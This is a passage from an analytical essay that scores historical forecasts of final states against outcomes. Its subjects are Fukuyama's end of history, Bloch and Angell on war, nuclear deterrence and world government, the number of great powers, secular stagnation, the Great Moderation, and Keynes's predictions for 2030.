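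Wealth seems to protect democracies less against gradual erosion than against collapse. Dean (2024) reports on a study led by Cornell political scientists that found democratic decline in nearly 40 countries since 1990, half of them above the income that was supposed to make them safe. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, argues that inequality now predicts such erosion better than wealth does. Many of these countries still hold elections that the government can lose, so their declines are not collapses of the kind Przeworski and Limongi counted.

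Researchers also disagree about whether income is what protects democracies. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* finds that the link between income and democracy disappears after allowing for historical differences that could have made some countries both rich and democratic. But *Debate: Why Democracies Survive* (2022), using data from 1920 to 2019, concludes that high economic development still sustains multiparty rule. The safest reading is that democracies in rich countries have rarely collapsed, and that researchers have not established why. The United States will be a hard test of this pattern because it is far richer than any country whose democracy has collapsed, yet Przeworski, who sees no worldwide crisis, thinks that American democracy is "truly in danger".

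### Whether the thesis can be scored

Fukuyama's defenders say that these figures don't test his thesis, because he was writing about ideals. The New Republic argues that no other model has gained worldwide appeal, whether Russian kleptocracy, Iranian theocracy or China's mix of markets and one-party rule. Many autocrats still hold elections, which suggests that they need to look democratic. The thesis also had no deadline, so a bad 20 years can't refute it. Fukuyama compared democratic setbacks to business cycles, which don't disprove long-term economic growth.

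But economists can measure growth and say how deep a slump would have to be before they gave up on the trend. Fukuyama did not say how far democracy would have to retreat before he gave up his thesis. If the spread of democracy supports the thesis and its retreat is only a cycle, no event counts against the thesis, and it cannot be scored. The New Republic concedes that critics could fairly make this complaint.

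Mounk tries to rescue the thesis by working out what would count against it. If liberal democracy satisfies the desire for recognition, its citizens should value it and reject authoritarian alternatives, and people who live under other systems should be dissatisfied with them. Mounk thinks the first condition has already failed, because surveys show more openness to authoritarian alternatives and Hungarians did not defend their democracy. In 2020 he thought it too early to judge the second, and suggested that regimes like Orbán's might turn out to be temporary departures from liberal democracy. Orbán's later defeat fits that suggestion.

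China is much harder to fit in. The New Republic admits that widespread demands for recognition have largely failed to appear there, and calls the survival of China's system a direct rebuttal to Fukuyama's optimism. Przeworski explains such survival by arguing that people tend to accept the regime they live under when they see no organised alternative. If that is right, a government doesn't need an ideal with worldwide appeal to last. Liberal democracy could then still have no serious rival as an ideal while most people continue to live under other systems.

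Fukuyama has changed his position, though he still considers liberal democracy the ideal. In a 2025 interview, IAI's *Francis Fukuyama warns Trump is not a realist*, he said that democracy had been in retreat since about 2008 and that he had not expected Americans to vote for a demagogue like Donald Trump. But he still had not seen a form of society higher than liberal democracy with a market economy. In 2026 he told the magazine Prospect that the end of history might be "a sort of cyclical thing". In his account, people who have never lived under a dictatorship take liberalism for granted and experiment with illiberal governments, then return to liberalism once they learn how bad these are.

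A cycle can still be a final settled state if democracy always returns. This version is easier to test than Fukuyama's original claim, because support for democracy should weaken among generations that have known nothing else and recover after a period of illiberal rule. But Fukuyama would have to say how long a country can go without democracy before the change counts as permanent.

Fukuyama's thesis, read as a forecast about where most people will live, scores "partly" for arrival, since half the world's people lived in democracies of some kind in 2005 but only 17% lived in liberal ones. For persistence it scores "ended" when measured by population, though the forecast had no deadline and the share could rise again. Measured by country, most of the gains since 1989 are still standing. The claim that liberal democracy has no rival with universal appeal is also still standing, but whether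 it will ever have one cannot be scored.

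## Weapons expected to end war or fix the number of great powers

Fukuyama expected wars to continue after the end of history. Other forecasters thought that war would end because new weapons had made it too destructive, or that weapons would determine how many great powers there could be. Several of them set out their reasoning step by step, so readers can find the step that failed.

### Bloch and the impossible war

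The Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war, published in Russian in 1898. The English edition of the last volume, *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), opens with a long conversation between Bloch and the journalist W. T. Stead, who chose the title. Bloch used "war" to mean only war between great powers, excluding colonial campaigns and "frontier brawls".

Bloch's argument started with the rifle. An infantryman could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, his smokeless powder did not give away his position, and his bullets flew flat enough to hit anyone in their path for a mile or more. Bloch cited an estimate that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed 300 yards. He concluded that every army would dig in and that neither side could win a decisive battle.

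The war would then become a test of how long whole populations could hold out. Bloch expected ten million men under arms, and calculated that feeding them would cost £1.46 billion a year, more than the total cost of all European wars between 1815 and 1878. Germany already relied on imports for 102 days of bread a year, and mobilisation would take at least half its able-bodied farm workers. Bloch concluded that famine and bankruptcy would break up society, so war had become impossible "except at the price of suicide".

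The First World War matched much of this description. From late 1914, trenches stretched from the North Sea to Switzerland, and neither side could break through for more than three years. Hunger weakened Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, and all three monarchies fell.

Bloch was less reliable on which countries would collapse and when. He told Stead that Russia could bear a long war best because it grew more food than it needed, yet Russia collapsed first, after bread ran short in the capital. *Overcoming War* (Sapper, 2008) credits Bloch's full study with predicting revolution in Russia, so Bloch may have been less confident than he sounded. He also doubted that even the richest country could bear the expense, but governments borrowed and printed money and fought on for four years.

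Bloch used "impossible" in two senses. Usually he meant that no country could win a great war without ruining itself, and he admitted that nations might start one anyway. But he also told Stead that "there will be no war in the future", because no nation willingly commits suicide. That reasoning failed in 1914 because the governments that went to war did not think they were committing suicide. Most of their generals planned for a quick victory. Bloch had partly seen the problem, complaining that rulers refused to consider the consequences of war, just as people avoid thinking about their own deaths.

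The stalemate did not last either. Bloch thought a few terrible defeats would make armies abandon such attacks "for ever". By 1918 tanks, aircraft and better-coordinated artillery could break a trench line, and in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks. Bloch had studied the weapons of the 1890s closely and assumed that later inventions would keep favouring the defender.

His forecast of peace between great powers therefore scores "no" for arrival, even though he described the next great war better than most professional soldiers did.

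### Angell and the profits of conquest

The preface to the British writer Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910) describes his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". Many people remember him for saying, shortly before 1914, that trade had made war impossible, but the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that he never said this.

Angell meant that conquest no longer made the conqueror richer. In a modern economy most wealth depends on credit and contracts. If an invader confiscates property, credit collapses, which also hurts the invader's own banks and customers. If the invader respects property, the wealth stays with its owners. Angell noted that no individual German had gained "a single mark's worth" of property when Germany annexed Alsace. He also pointed out that Belgian government bonds paying 3% stood at 96 while German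 ones stood at 82, so investors evidently did not think a large army made a country a safer borrower.

People began misreading Norman Angell before the First World War. When war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, Winston Churchill mocked people who had called the danger of war an illusion, and the Review of Reviews ran an article on "The Débâcle of Norman Angell". Angell replied in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912) that "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits". He wrote that war was likely or unlikely depending on whether the parties acted wisely or foolishly.

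So Angell did not forecast a final state, and the outbreak of war in 1914 is no evidence against him. His economic claim has a mixed record. Britain and France ended the First World War deep in debt, and Germany paid only a fraction of the reparations they demanded. But Angell's claim that exacting tribute from a conquered people was economically impossible was too strong. The political scientist Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless occupier can take a great deal from an industrial country. In some years Nazi Germany took more than a third of what occupied France produced.

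### World government or destruction

The atomic bomb raised Bloch's question again in a harsher form. People forecasting its effects said that humanity had to choose between one world authority and ruin, much as some people now say about AI. The Nation's *Atom Bomb*, published on 18 August 1945, twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima, was subtitled "One World or None".

The next year a new organisation of atomic scientists used the same words as the title of a one-dollar paperback. It sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2007), which published it. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard were among the contributors. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made much the same case in articles, talks and speeches. In 1946 he wrote that the only way to prevent great wars permanently was "an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force".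 Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. No defence can stop an attack with atomic bombs.
2. The American monopoly will not last.
3. Great powers that remain sovereign will sooner or later go to war with each other.
4. Such a war will become atomic, whatever the powers have promised.
5. An atomic war will destroy civilisation.

If all five are true, the world must either form a government strong enough to prevent war or be destroyed.

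People who knew the equipment made the case against defence. Time's *World War III Preview*, a review of the book, describes a chapter in which the radar expert Louis Ridenour explained why many bombs would always get through and why a few would be enough. General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the US Army Air Forces, estimated that with $200 million worth of atomic bombs, his B-29s could have done all their damage to Japan in a single day.

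The scientists relied on history for their claim that war was bound to come. "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable," Einstein said, as quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. The claim did not seem far-fetched, since two world wars had begun within 25 years of each other.

Russell argued that treaties would not keep such a war from becoming atomic. In a speech that The Spectator (1947) reported, he called resolutions outlawing the bomb futile. He said international inspection might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime, but a government at war would throw the inspectors out and start building. He therefore wanted a world government to hold the main weapons. Szilard was more hopeful about inspection.

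Russell told the same audience that another world war would probably end all human, animal and plant life, according to N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*. This was a large exaggeration in 1947, when the United States had about a dozen bombs, but it became less of one as arsenals grew to tens of thousands of weapons.

Forecasters differed about timing. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), written for the Atlantic, Einstein called world government "certain to come in time", in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008). He thought that if another world war came first, the victor would impose it. He also wanted to forbid member countries from leaving, although he saw that this could lead to civil war. Russell saw more urgency. In a BBC talk that *Britain's Fate in Atomic War* reported in March 1947, he said that people had to accept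 an entirely new political and military order "within a few" years or expect a worldwide disaster.

Russell wanted the West to use its temporary advantage to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused to accept world government or international control of atomic energy. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this position from a simple call to attack the Soviet Union. The United States never issued such an ultimatum, and it lost its atomic monopoly when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

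### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The American government tried a more modest version of international control. A board under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, drew up *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) for a committee that Dean Acheson chaired. It proposed an international authority that would itself run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. Any national uranium plant would then break the rules, so inspectors would not need to guess what it was for.

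The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and the controls set up later.

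Each plan left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The Spectator's *The Dominating Atom* (1946) said in September that Russia's silence "cannot be mistaken for inactivity". In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council and it went no further.

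Even if a world authority was the only safe outcome, the argument for world government did not establish that the great powers could reach it by steps that each of them would agree to take.

### Orwell and Brodie on a balance of bombs

Less than three months after Hiroshima, George Orwell described a different outcome in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), based on how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought cheap, simple weapons such as muskets had generally helped ordinary people resist, while tanks and battleships had strengthened governments. A bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended national sovereignty or civilisation, but the actual bomb seemed to require an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage.

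Orwell therefore expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to own the bomb and divide the world. They would tacitly agree never to use it on each other, and might threaten only people who could not retaliate. Large wars would probably end, and a "peace that is no peace" would go on indefinitely. He found it hard to see what could upset this balance except slow changes in population.

Bernard Brodie, a military strategist at Yale, offered a reason why such a tacit agreement would hold. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which he edited and contributed to, had circulated in draft that February as *Atomic Power and World Order*. Brodie reasoned that a government attacks when it expects to gain. If its victim will still have some bombs after the first strike, the attacker will lose its own cities even if it wins the war. Each side therefore needs to protect its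 ability to hit back. The military's main purpose had been to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

This is the theory of deterrence. Deterrence doesn't require the two sides to trust each other, sign an agreement or have equal forces. In Brodie's example, if 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy either country's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000.

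### Which premise failed

The scientists wrongly assumed that sovereign great powers are bound to go to war with each other. They had worked out the damage the bomb would do to a city but paid too little attention to how it would affect governments' decisions. Leaders who started earlier wars had usually thought they could win. A leader whose own cities would be destroyed had much less reason to think so, which made the past frequency of war a poor guide to the future.

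The premise that any such war would become atomic has also held up poorly, at least for small wars. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and again in May 2025. In the 2025 conflict, India attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

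Fear of ruin has prevented a great war since 1945, although it did not in 1914, when the ruin was harder to picture. Bloch had also argued that governments would not choose suicide, but the ruin he predicted was slow, and his prediction depended on a long chain of reasoning about rifles, wheat and government debt. A general who read Bloch could still hope that a better plan would get his troops across the 300 yards, whereas leaders after Hiroshima could see the destruction in photographs.

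Luck may have played a large part too. John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 5% a year, it would have had about a 2% chance. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is therefore strong evidence against Russell's view that disaster was only a few years away, but weak evidence against a risk of 1% a year, which would make nuclear war more likely than not within 70 years. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset has calculated that the long peace between great powers would have to last at least another century before researchers could statistically distinguish it from chance.

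Neither world government nor destruction has happened. Russell's forecast that one or the other would come within a few years was therefore wrong. Einstein forecast an eventual world government but gave no date, so his forecast can't yet be marked wrong.

Orwell did much better. The great powers never agreed to abolish the bomb, but they have not used it on each other or fought a world war, so his forecast still holds on these points. His two or three super-states lasted only until 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. Its thousands of nuclear weapons were no help against economic failure or republics that wanted to leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) notes that Orwell, like everyone else in 1945, did not consider what would happen if a super-state collapsed.

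Orwell also thought the bomb might take away exploited peoples' power to revolt, but the European empires broke up within a few decades, and Vietnam outlasted both France and the United States in war. The chemist Harold Urey predicted in *One World or None* that the arms race would bring military dictatorship to America well before any bombs fell. The United States, Britain and France all kept elected governments through the Cold War, however, and many other countries became democracies.

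### The balance in 2026

Nine countries had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for military use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The total peaked at roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that it is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use rose by about 130 in a year.

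The treaties governing these arsenals have weakened. New START, the last agreement that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It also required both countries to declare how many weapons they had deployed, so outsiders now rely more on estimates. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons, failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final document.

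Brodie's mechanism depends on each side being confident that it can strike back, not on treaties, so the decline of treaties doesn't show that deterrence is about to fail. A highly effective missile defence could remove the other side's confidence, and the United States is planning a system called Golden Dome at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. SIPRI also warns that leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear states may not get accurate information in a crisis or act rationally. Deterrence could therefore fail because of new technology or human error, even though no nuclear power would gain by starting a full-scale war.

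### How many countries would have the bomb

Orwell's view that only three or four countries could build a bomb was out of date within 20 years. By 1963 people more commonly feared that nearly every country would have one. At a press conference that March (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*), President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

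The third column of the table gives a simple baseline for judging these numbers. Four countries tested their first nuclear bomb between 1945 and 1963, and the column assumes that pace continued.

| Year | Kennedy's warning | Earlier pace continued | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 2026 | None given | 18 | 9 |

The number of nuclear-armed states is uncertain for 1970 because Israel has never acknowledged its weapons, and for 1975 because India tested a device in 1974 but did not build an arsenal until later. Kennedy's figures were much too high for both years, and the straight-line projection was about right. Since then, nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than that projection implied.

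Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so it would be unfair to call it simply wrong. He said this might happen "unless we are successful" when explaining why he wanted a nuclear test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban five months later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The United States also protected allies that could have built their own bombs, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. A warning that leads people to prevent the danger will look like a bad forecast, and we can't know whether Kennedy's numbers would have come true without the treaties.

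North Korea, one of the world's poorer countries, has perhaps 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, so money is evidently not the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons. Most governments that could afford a bomb have decided against one. Because they can change their minds, the number of nuclear-armed states is less stable than it would be if they could not build one.

### How many great powers there would be

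Forecasts about the number of great powers began before the atomic bomb existed. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the American political theorist James Burnham predicted that the world would divide into three super-states, built around the industries of the United States, Germany and Japan. None would be able to conquer the others. He expected the Soviet Union to split, with its western half drawn towards Germany and its eastern half towards Japan.

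Four years later the Allies had occupied both Germany and Japan. In his essay on the bomb, Orwell called this part of Burnham's forecast a miscalculation that did not affect the main argument, and said that Burnham's picture of the world "has turned out to be correct". But he had to replace Germany with Russia and Japan with China, and he admitted that the Chinese super-state was "still potential rather than actual". After he had replaced two of the three powers, very little of the original forecast was left except that there would be three.

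Orwell was much harsher in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946). He found that each of Burnham's predictions assumed that whatever was happening at the time would continue. While Germany was winning, Burnham expected a German victory. When German troops were deep inside the Soviet Union, he treated it as beaten. Once Soviet armies were advancing, he wrote of Stalin as the coming master of Europe and Asia. Orwell blamed the worship of power, because to those who worship it "whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible".

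The same essay predicted that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish. That forecast held up well, but it contradicted Orwell's own warning, in his October 1945 essay on the bomb, that the world might be entering an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". In that earlier essay, Orwell too had extended a trend. He counted five states able to wage large-scale war in 1939 and three in 1945, and supposed that there would ultimately be two.

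By the 1960s there were two great powers, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that this was the safest number. By stability he meant that the system would last and would adjust to change peacefully. With several great powers, a country's safety depends on its allies, and it may have to follow an ally into a war or may misjudge which side others will take. With only two, each superpower depends mostly on its own strength and watches the other everywhere, so it can withstand the loss of an ally. The Soviet Union's break with China in the 1960s was a good test of this, because it was one of the largest changes of alliance in modern history. The superpowers adjusted to it without a war.

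Waltz later recalled that he had expected two-power rivalry to last through the century, but it ended nine years before that. He had explained well why neither superpower would destroy the other, but his explanation left out the possibility that one of them would collapse on its own. The forecast scores "yes" for arrival, because the two-power system already existed, and "ended" for persistence. The system's peaceful end fits the other half of his claim.

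The columnist Charles Krauthammer was one of the first to say what would replace the two-superpower order. *The Unipolar Moment* (1990) argued that only one superpower was left, although many people expected Germany and Japan to become its equals. Krauthammer did not call this permanent and expected powers equal to the United States to appear in "perhaps another generation or so". In 2002, after America's quick defeat of the Taliban government in Afghanistan, he wrote that the moment had become an era. He lengthened his forecast while the United States was winning, a habit Orwell had criticised in Burnham.

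The political scientist William Wohlforth gave the fullest argument that American dominance would last, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that the United States was the first leading state to be ahead in military, economic and technological power at once, and that countries trying to resist it would first alarm their own neighbours. If China built up its forces, for example, Japan and India would have more reason to worry than the United States, which has an ocean on either side. Wohlforth thought that if Washington acted sensibly, unipolarity might last as long as the two-power system had.

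How many great powers there are today depends on what one counts. Russia and the United States together have about 83% of the warheads available for use, so by that measure there are still two great powers, the same two as in 1964. China has only about 620 warheads, though Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's. China's is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger after adjusting for price levels. The United States still spends roughly three times as much as China on its armed forces and has far more allies. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in 2023 that the United States still had no equal.

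Krauthammer's original forecast has held up well, because American dominance lasted for decades and the main challenger took about a generation to emerge. Wohlforth's forecast is still open, because the two-power system lasted about 45 years and American dominance would have to continue until the mid-2030s to match it.

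## An economy at rest and the end of human work

Economists have also predicted final states, in which growth stops, recessions disappear, or machines leave most people with nothing useful to do. These forecasts are easier to check than those about government or war because statisticians have long measured output, working hours and jobs.

### Mill's stationary state

John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, gave the best-known account of an economy at rest in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He argued that as owners of capital invest more, they use up the best opportunities and their profits fall. Eventually profits are too low to make further saving worthwhile, and capital stops growing. Mill thought a rich country was always within "a hand's breadth" of this point, and that inventions, cheap imported food and investment abroad kept postponing it.

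Earlier economists had dreaded the stationary state, but Mill rather looked forward to it. He thought only capital and population would stop growing. Culture and morals could still improve, and inventions could shorten the working day instead of enlarging fortunes.

Output per person in Britain has grown more than sevenfold since Mill wrote. The stationary state he predicted has not arrived, but he gave no date, so it still could. He correctly identified what would delay it, but he treated invention as an interruption when it turned out to be the main source of growth.

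### Hansen's lasting stagnation

In December 1938, the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen argued in an address to the American Economic Association that the American economy might be stuck with high unemployment. He spoke nine years after the stock market crash that disproved Irving Fisher's prediction of a lasting plateau in stock prices. Output had fallen by more than 25% between 1929 and 1933, recovered strongly until 1937, and then fallen again (Andolfatto, 2016, *Alvin Hansen's Secular Stagnation*).

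Hansen (1939), in *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, called the condition "secular stagnation", meaning long-term stagnation. Its signs were "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and persistent unemployment. He argued that if people earn $100 and spend $80, businesses have to invest the other $20, or goods go unsold and firms lay off workers. Businesses invest because the population is growing, new land is opening up, or a new invention needs a lot of capital.

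Hansen estimated that population growth had accounted for about 60% of American investment in the late nineteenth century and 40% of western Europe's. But the United States, which had gained 16 million people in the 1920s, was gaining only half as many in the 1930s, and the best forecasts for the 1940s were for a third of the 1920s figure. There was also no important new land left to settle. Inventions were the remaining source of investment, and they would have to come faster than ever before, but no industry as large as the railways or the car had appeared in the 1930s.

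He wrote that there was no basis for assuming either that great new industries were a thing of the past or that the next would arrive on time. According to Storm's *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth*, the original idea was that the feeble recovery "could become a permanent state", which is more a warning than a firm prediction.

Hansen's population forecast failed first. The United States gained about 19 million people in the 1940s, more than three times what he expected, and 28 million in the 1950s. The added people needed houses, schools and roads. Unemployment almost vanished during the Second World War and averaged about 4.5% in the 1950s.

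One good defence of Hansen is that he predicted a shortfall in *private* investment, and federal spending rose from about 8% of output in 1938 to about 17% in the mid-1950s. Nobody can know whether private investment would have been enough if the government had stayed small. But the shortage of people and new industries that led him to expect stagnation did not last.

In *Secular stagnation*, Backhouse and Boianovsky counted how often the term appeared in an archive of academic journals. Its use rose until 1950 and then declined, and by 2013 economists had largely stopped discussing the idea. The economist Larry Summers revived it that November to explain the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, as Conversable Economist's *Secular Stagnation* (2013) describes. Both times, economists took up the idea of permanent stagnation after a bad slump, when it seemed most plausible.

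Hansen's forecast scores "no" for arrival if stagnation had to outlast the Depression. If the late 1930s count as stagnation, it scores "yes" for arrival and "ended" for persistence, because the stagnation ended within about three years of his address.

### The claim that economists had solved depressions

In 2003 another president of the same association, Robert Lucas, took the opposite view. Lucas, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on how people's expectations affect the economy, declared in *Macroeconomic Priorities* that the problem of preventing depressions was "solved, for all practical purposes", and had been for decades. He was mainly arguing that governments had little left to gain from smoothing out spending and a lot to gain from giving people better incentives to work and save.

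A year later Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave a speech about how calm the economy had become, *The Great Moderation* (Bernanke 2004). He reported that the variability of quarterly growth had halved since the mid-1980s and the variability of inflation had fallen by about two-thirds. The United States had had only two recessions since 1984, both mild, compared with four in the 15 years before that.

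Bernanke set out three possible explanations. The first was that the structure of the economy had changed, partly because of information technology. A firm with a warehouse full of unsold fridges stops ordering more, which makes a downturn worse, but computers let firms track their sales and keep smaller stocks. The second was that central banks had become better at their job, and the third was that the economy had been lucky and suffered fewer shocks.

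Bernanke favoured better monetary policy as the explanation for why inflation and output had both become steadier. In standard models, a central bank that is already doing its best can make inflation steadier only by letting output swing more. When oil prices jump, for example, it can raise interest rates to hold down prices, which deepens the fall in output, or it can protect output and accept more inflation. Since both had become steadier, either the economy had become calmer or central banks had been doing badly before. Bernanke thought the Federal Reserve had done very badly in the 1970s, when it believed that a little more inflation would keep unemployment permanently low.

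Bernanke reported evidence against his own view. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson had simulated the years after 1984 with the old monetary policy. They found that inflation would have been worse but output about as steady as it actually was, which suggested that the steadiness was due to luck. Bernanke said that if luck was the main cause, there was no particular reason to expect the calm to continue. He was still "optimistic for the future", because he was confident that central bankers would remember the lessons of the 1970s.

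The next crisis had more in common with the 1930s. American house prices fell from 2006, and banks and investment funds that had borrowed heavily to invest in mortgages began to fail. Output fell by about 4% between late 2007 and mid-2009, and unemployment reached 10%. Good stock control does little to help a firm whose bank has stopped lending. Some economists, following Hyman Minsky, think the long calm helped cause the crisis by making heavy borrowing look safe.

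Lucas had known about this gap. Econlib's *Lucas on Keynes* (2016) quotes another of his 2003 papers, where he admitted that the new theories "don't let us think about" the American 1930s or financial crises elsewhere. When a Time journalist asked whether he had changed his mind about depressions, he suggested waiting until one arrived.

Vox's *The Great Recession was awful* calls Lucas's claim simply untrue. That is too harsh if a depression means a slump on the scale of the 1930s, since output fell only about a sixth as much. By that definition, his claim still holds for the United States, though not for every rich country, since Greece lost about a quarter of its output after 2008. But avoiding a repeat of the 1930s took enormous bank rescues, near-zero interest rates and large deficits, so the problem was hardly one that people could stop worrying about.

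The Great Moderation that Bernanke described was real, so it scores "yes" for arrival, but it ended in 2008. The economy was steady again for most of the 2010s, until output fell by about 9% in the first half of 2020. Bet On It's *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" in Hindsight* is more lenient and predicts that the whole period since 1984 will remain calmer on average than 1960–83. That could be right, but a period that is calmer on average can still include severe recessions, so the average is little help to anyone who planned on there being no more of them.

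### Keynes on the year 2030

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Keynes had given the essay as a talk in 1928, before the Depression, and published it in October 1930, when many people in Britain thought economic progress was over. He told them they were suffering from growing pains, not old age.

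Keynes based his prediction on compound growth. Capital that grows by 2% a year increases more than sevenfold in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1% a year. As an example of compounding, he used the roughly £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth I had invested from Francis Drake's plunder. He calculated that this sum, growing at 3¼% a year, would roughly equal all of Britain's foreign investments in 1930.

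Keynes predicted that living standards would rise between fourfold and eightfold in a century, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Hansen estimated that output per person grew by about 1.5% a year in both western Europe and the United States before the First World War. At that rate, it would increase 4.4-fold in a century. The bottom of Keynes's range therefore only required growth to continue at about its old rate, but the top required sustained faster growth.

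It did in the United States, where output per person in 2022 was 7.3 times its 1930 level and even slow growth would take it to 7.9 times by 2030, according to Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century*. Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* puts Swiss incomes at about six times their 1930 level. Britain has grown the least of the three, to a little over four times its 1930 level.

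Keynes's forecast assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War broke the first assumption, and the world's population has quadrupled since he wrote. Incomes still rose as he predicted, so the broken assumptions don't excuse the parts of the forecast that failed.

In the rest of the essay, Keynes considered what people would do with the money. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because they want to be ahead. He admitted that relative needs might have no limit. But he thought absolute needs could soon be met, and that people would then prefer to spend their energy on something other than making money. He concluded that the struggle for subsistence was not "the permanent problem of the human race", and that the permanent one was how to live well with so much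 free time.

This prospect worried Keynes. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown, since people had spent thousands of years learning to strive and not to enjoy themselves. Most would still want some work, so he proposed sharing what was left as widely as possible, and wrote that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" might put off the problem for a long time. This was closer to a suggestion for sharing work than a forecast that everyone would work 15 hours a week by 2030, which is how people usually quote it. But the suggestion makes sense only if very little work remains.

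Full-time workers in rich countries still average 35 to 42 hours a week, according to *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024). Hours fell mostly before the last few decades, then levelled off even though technology kept improving. In Switzerland, the full-time week has fallen from about 47 hours in 1930 to 40, or to 35 after allowing for longer holidays. The lower figure is a cut of about a quarter, while the 15-hour week Keynes predicted would have required a cut of two-thirds.

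Keynes's prediction looks better when measured over a whole life. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculated that the number of hours a person in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work at home over a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011. This was rather more than Keynes would have expected, mainly because people live longer and spend many more years in retirement. The think tank AIER works out from Crafts's figures that a 15-hour week would have raised weekly leisure by 48%, so people gained about as much leisure as Keynes imagined, though mostly in retirement.

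### Why incomes rose and hours did not fall to match

Working hours stayed long for reasons other than technology. A Swiss worker who now earns six times the 1930 income in a 35-hour week could match that 1930 income by working about six hours a week, but very few people choose to.

One reason is that a higher wage affects working hours in two opposite ways. It lets people afford more time off, but it also means they lose more pay for each hour they take. Keynes considered only the first effect. The two have roughly cancelled out in recent decades, and *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* notes that higher incomes and more education have sometimes gone with longer hours.

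Keynes also seems to have pictured absolute needs as a fixed list. People in 1930 didn't feel the lack of antibiotics, a washing machine or broadband, but most people in rich countries would now find it hard to do without them. Other spending is relative in his sense. If every family works longer to afford a house near a good school, they bid up the price of the same houses, and a family that cuts its hours is outbid.

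*Revisiting Keynes*, edited by Pecchi and Piga, collects economists' answers to the same puzzle. One contributor, Richard Freeman of Harvard, had found earlier with Linda Bell that Americans work longer than Germans partly because American pay is more unequal, so getting ahead brings a larger reward. Workers may also have little choice, since few employers offer a well-paid job for two days a week. Crafts points out that long retirements make a 15-hour week harder to reach, because people have to save for them.

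The income forecast came true and still holds, but the 15-hour week has not arrived. The prediction that the economic problem would be solved, or at least within sight of solution, has partly come true. Most people in rich countries have enough to eat and somewhere to live, but they still care about money, and roughly one person in ten worldwide lives in extreme poverty.

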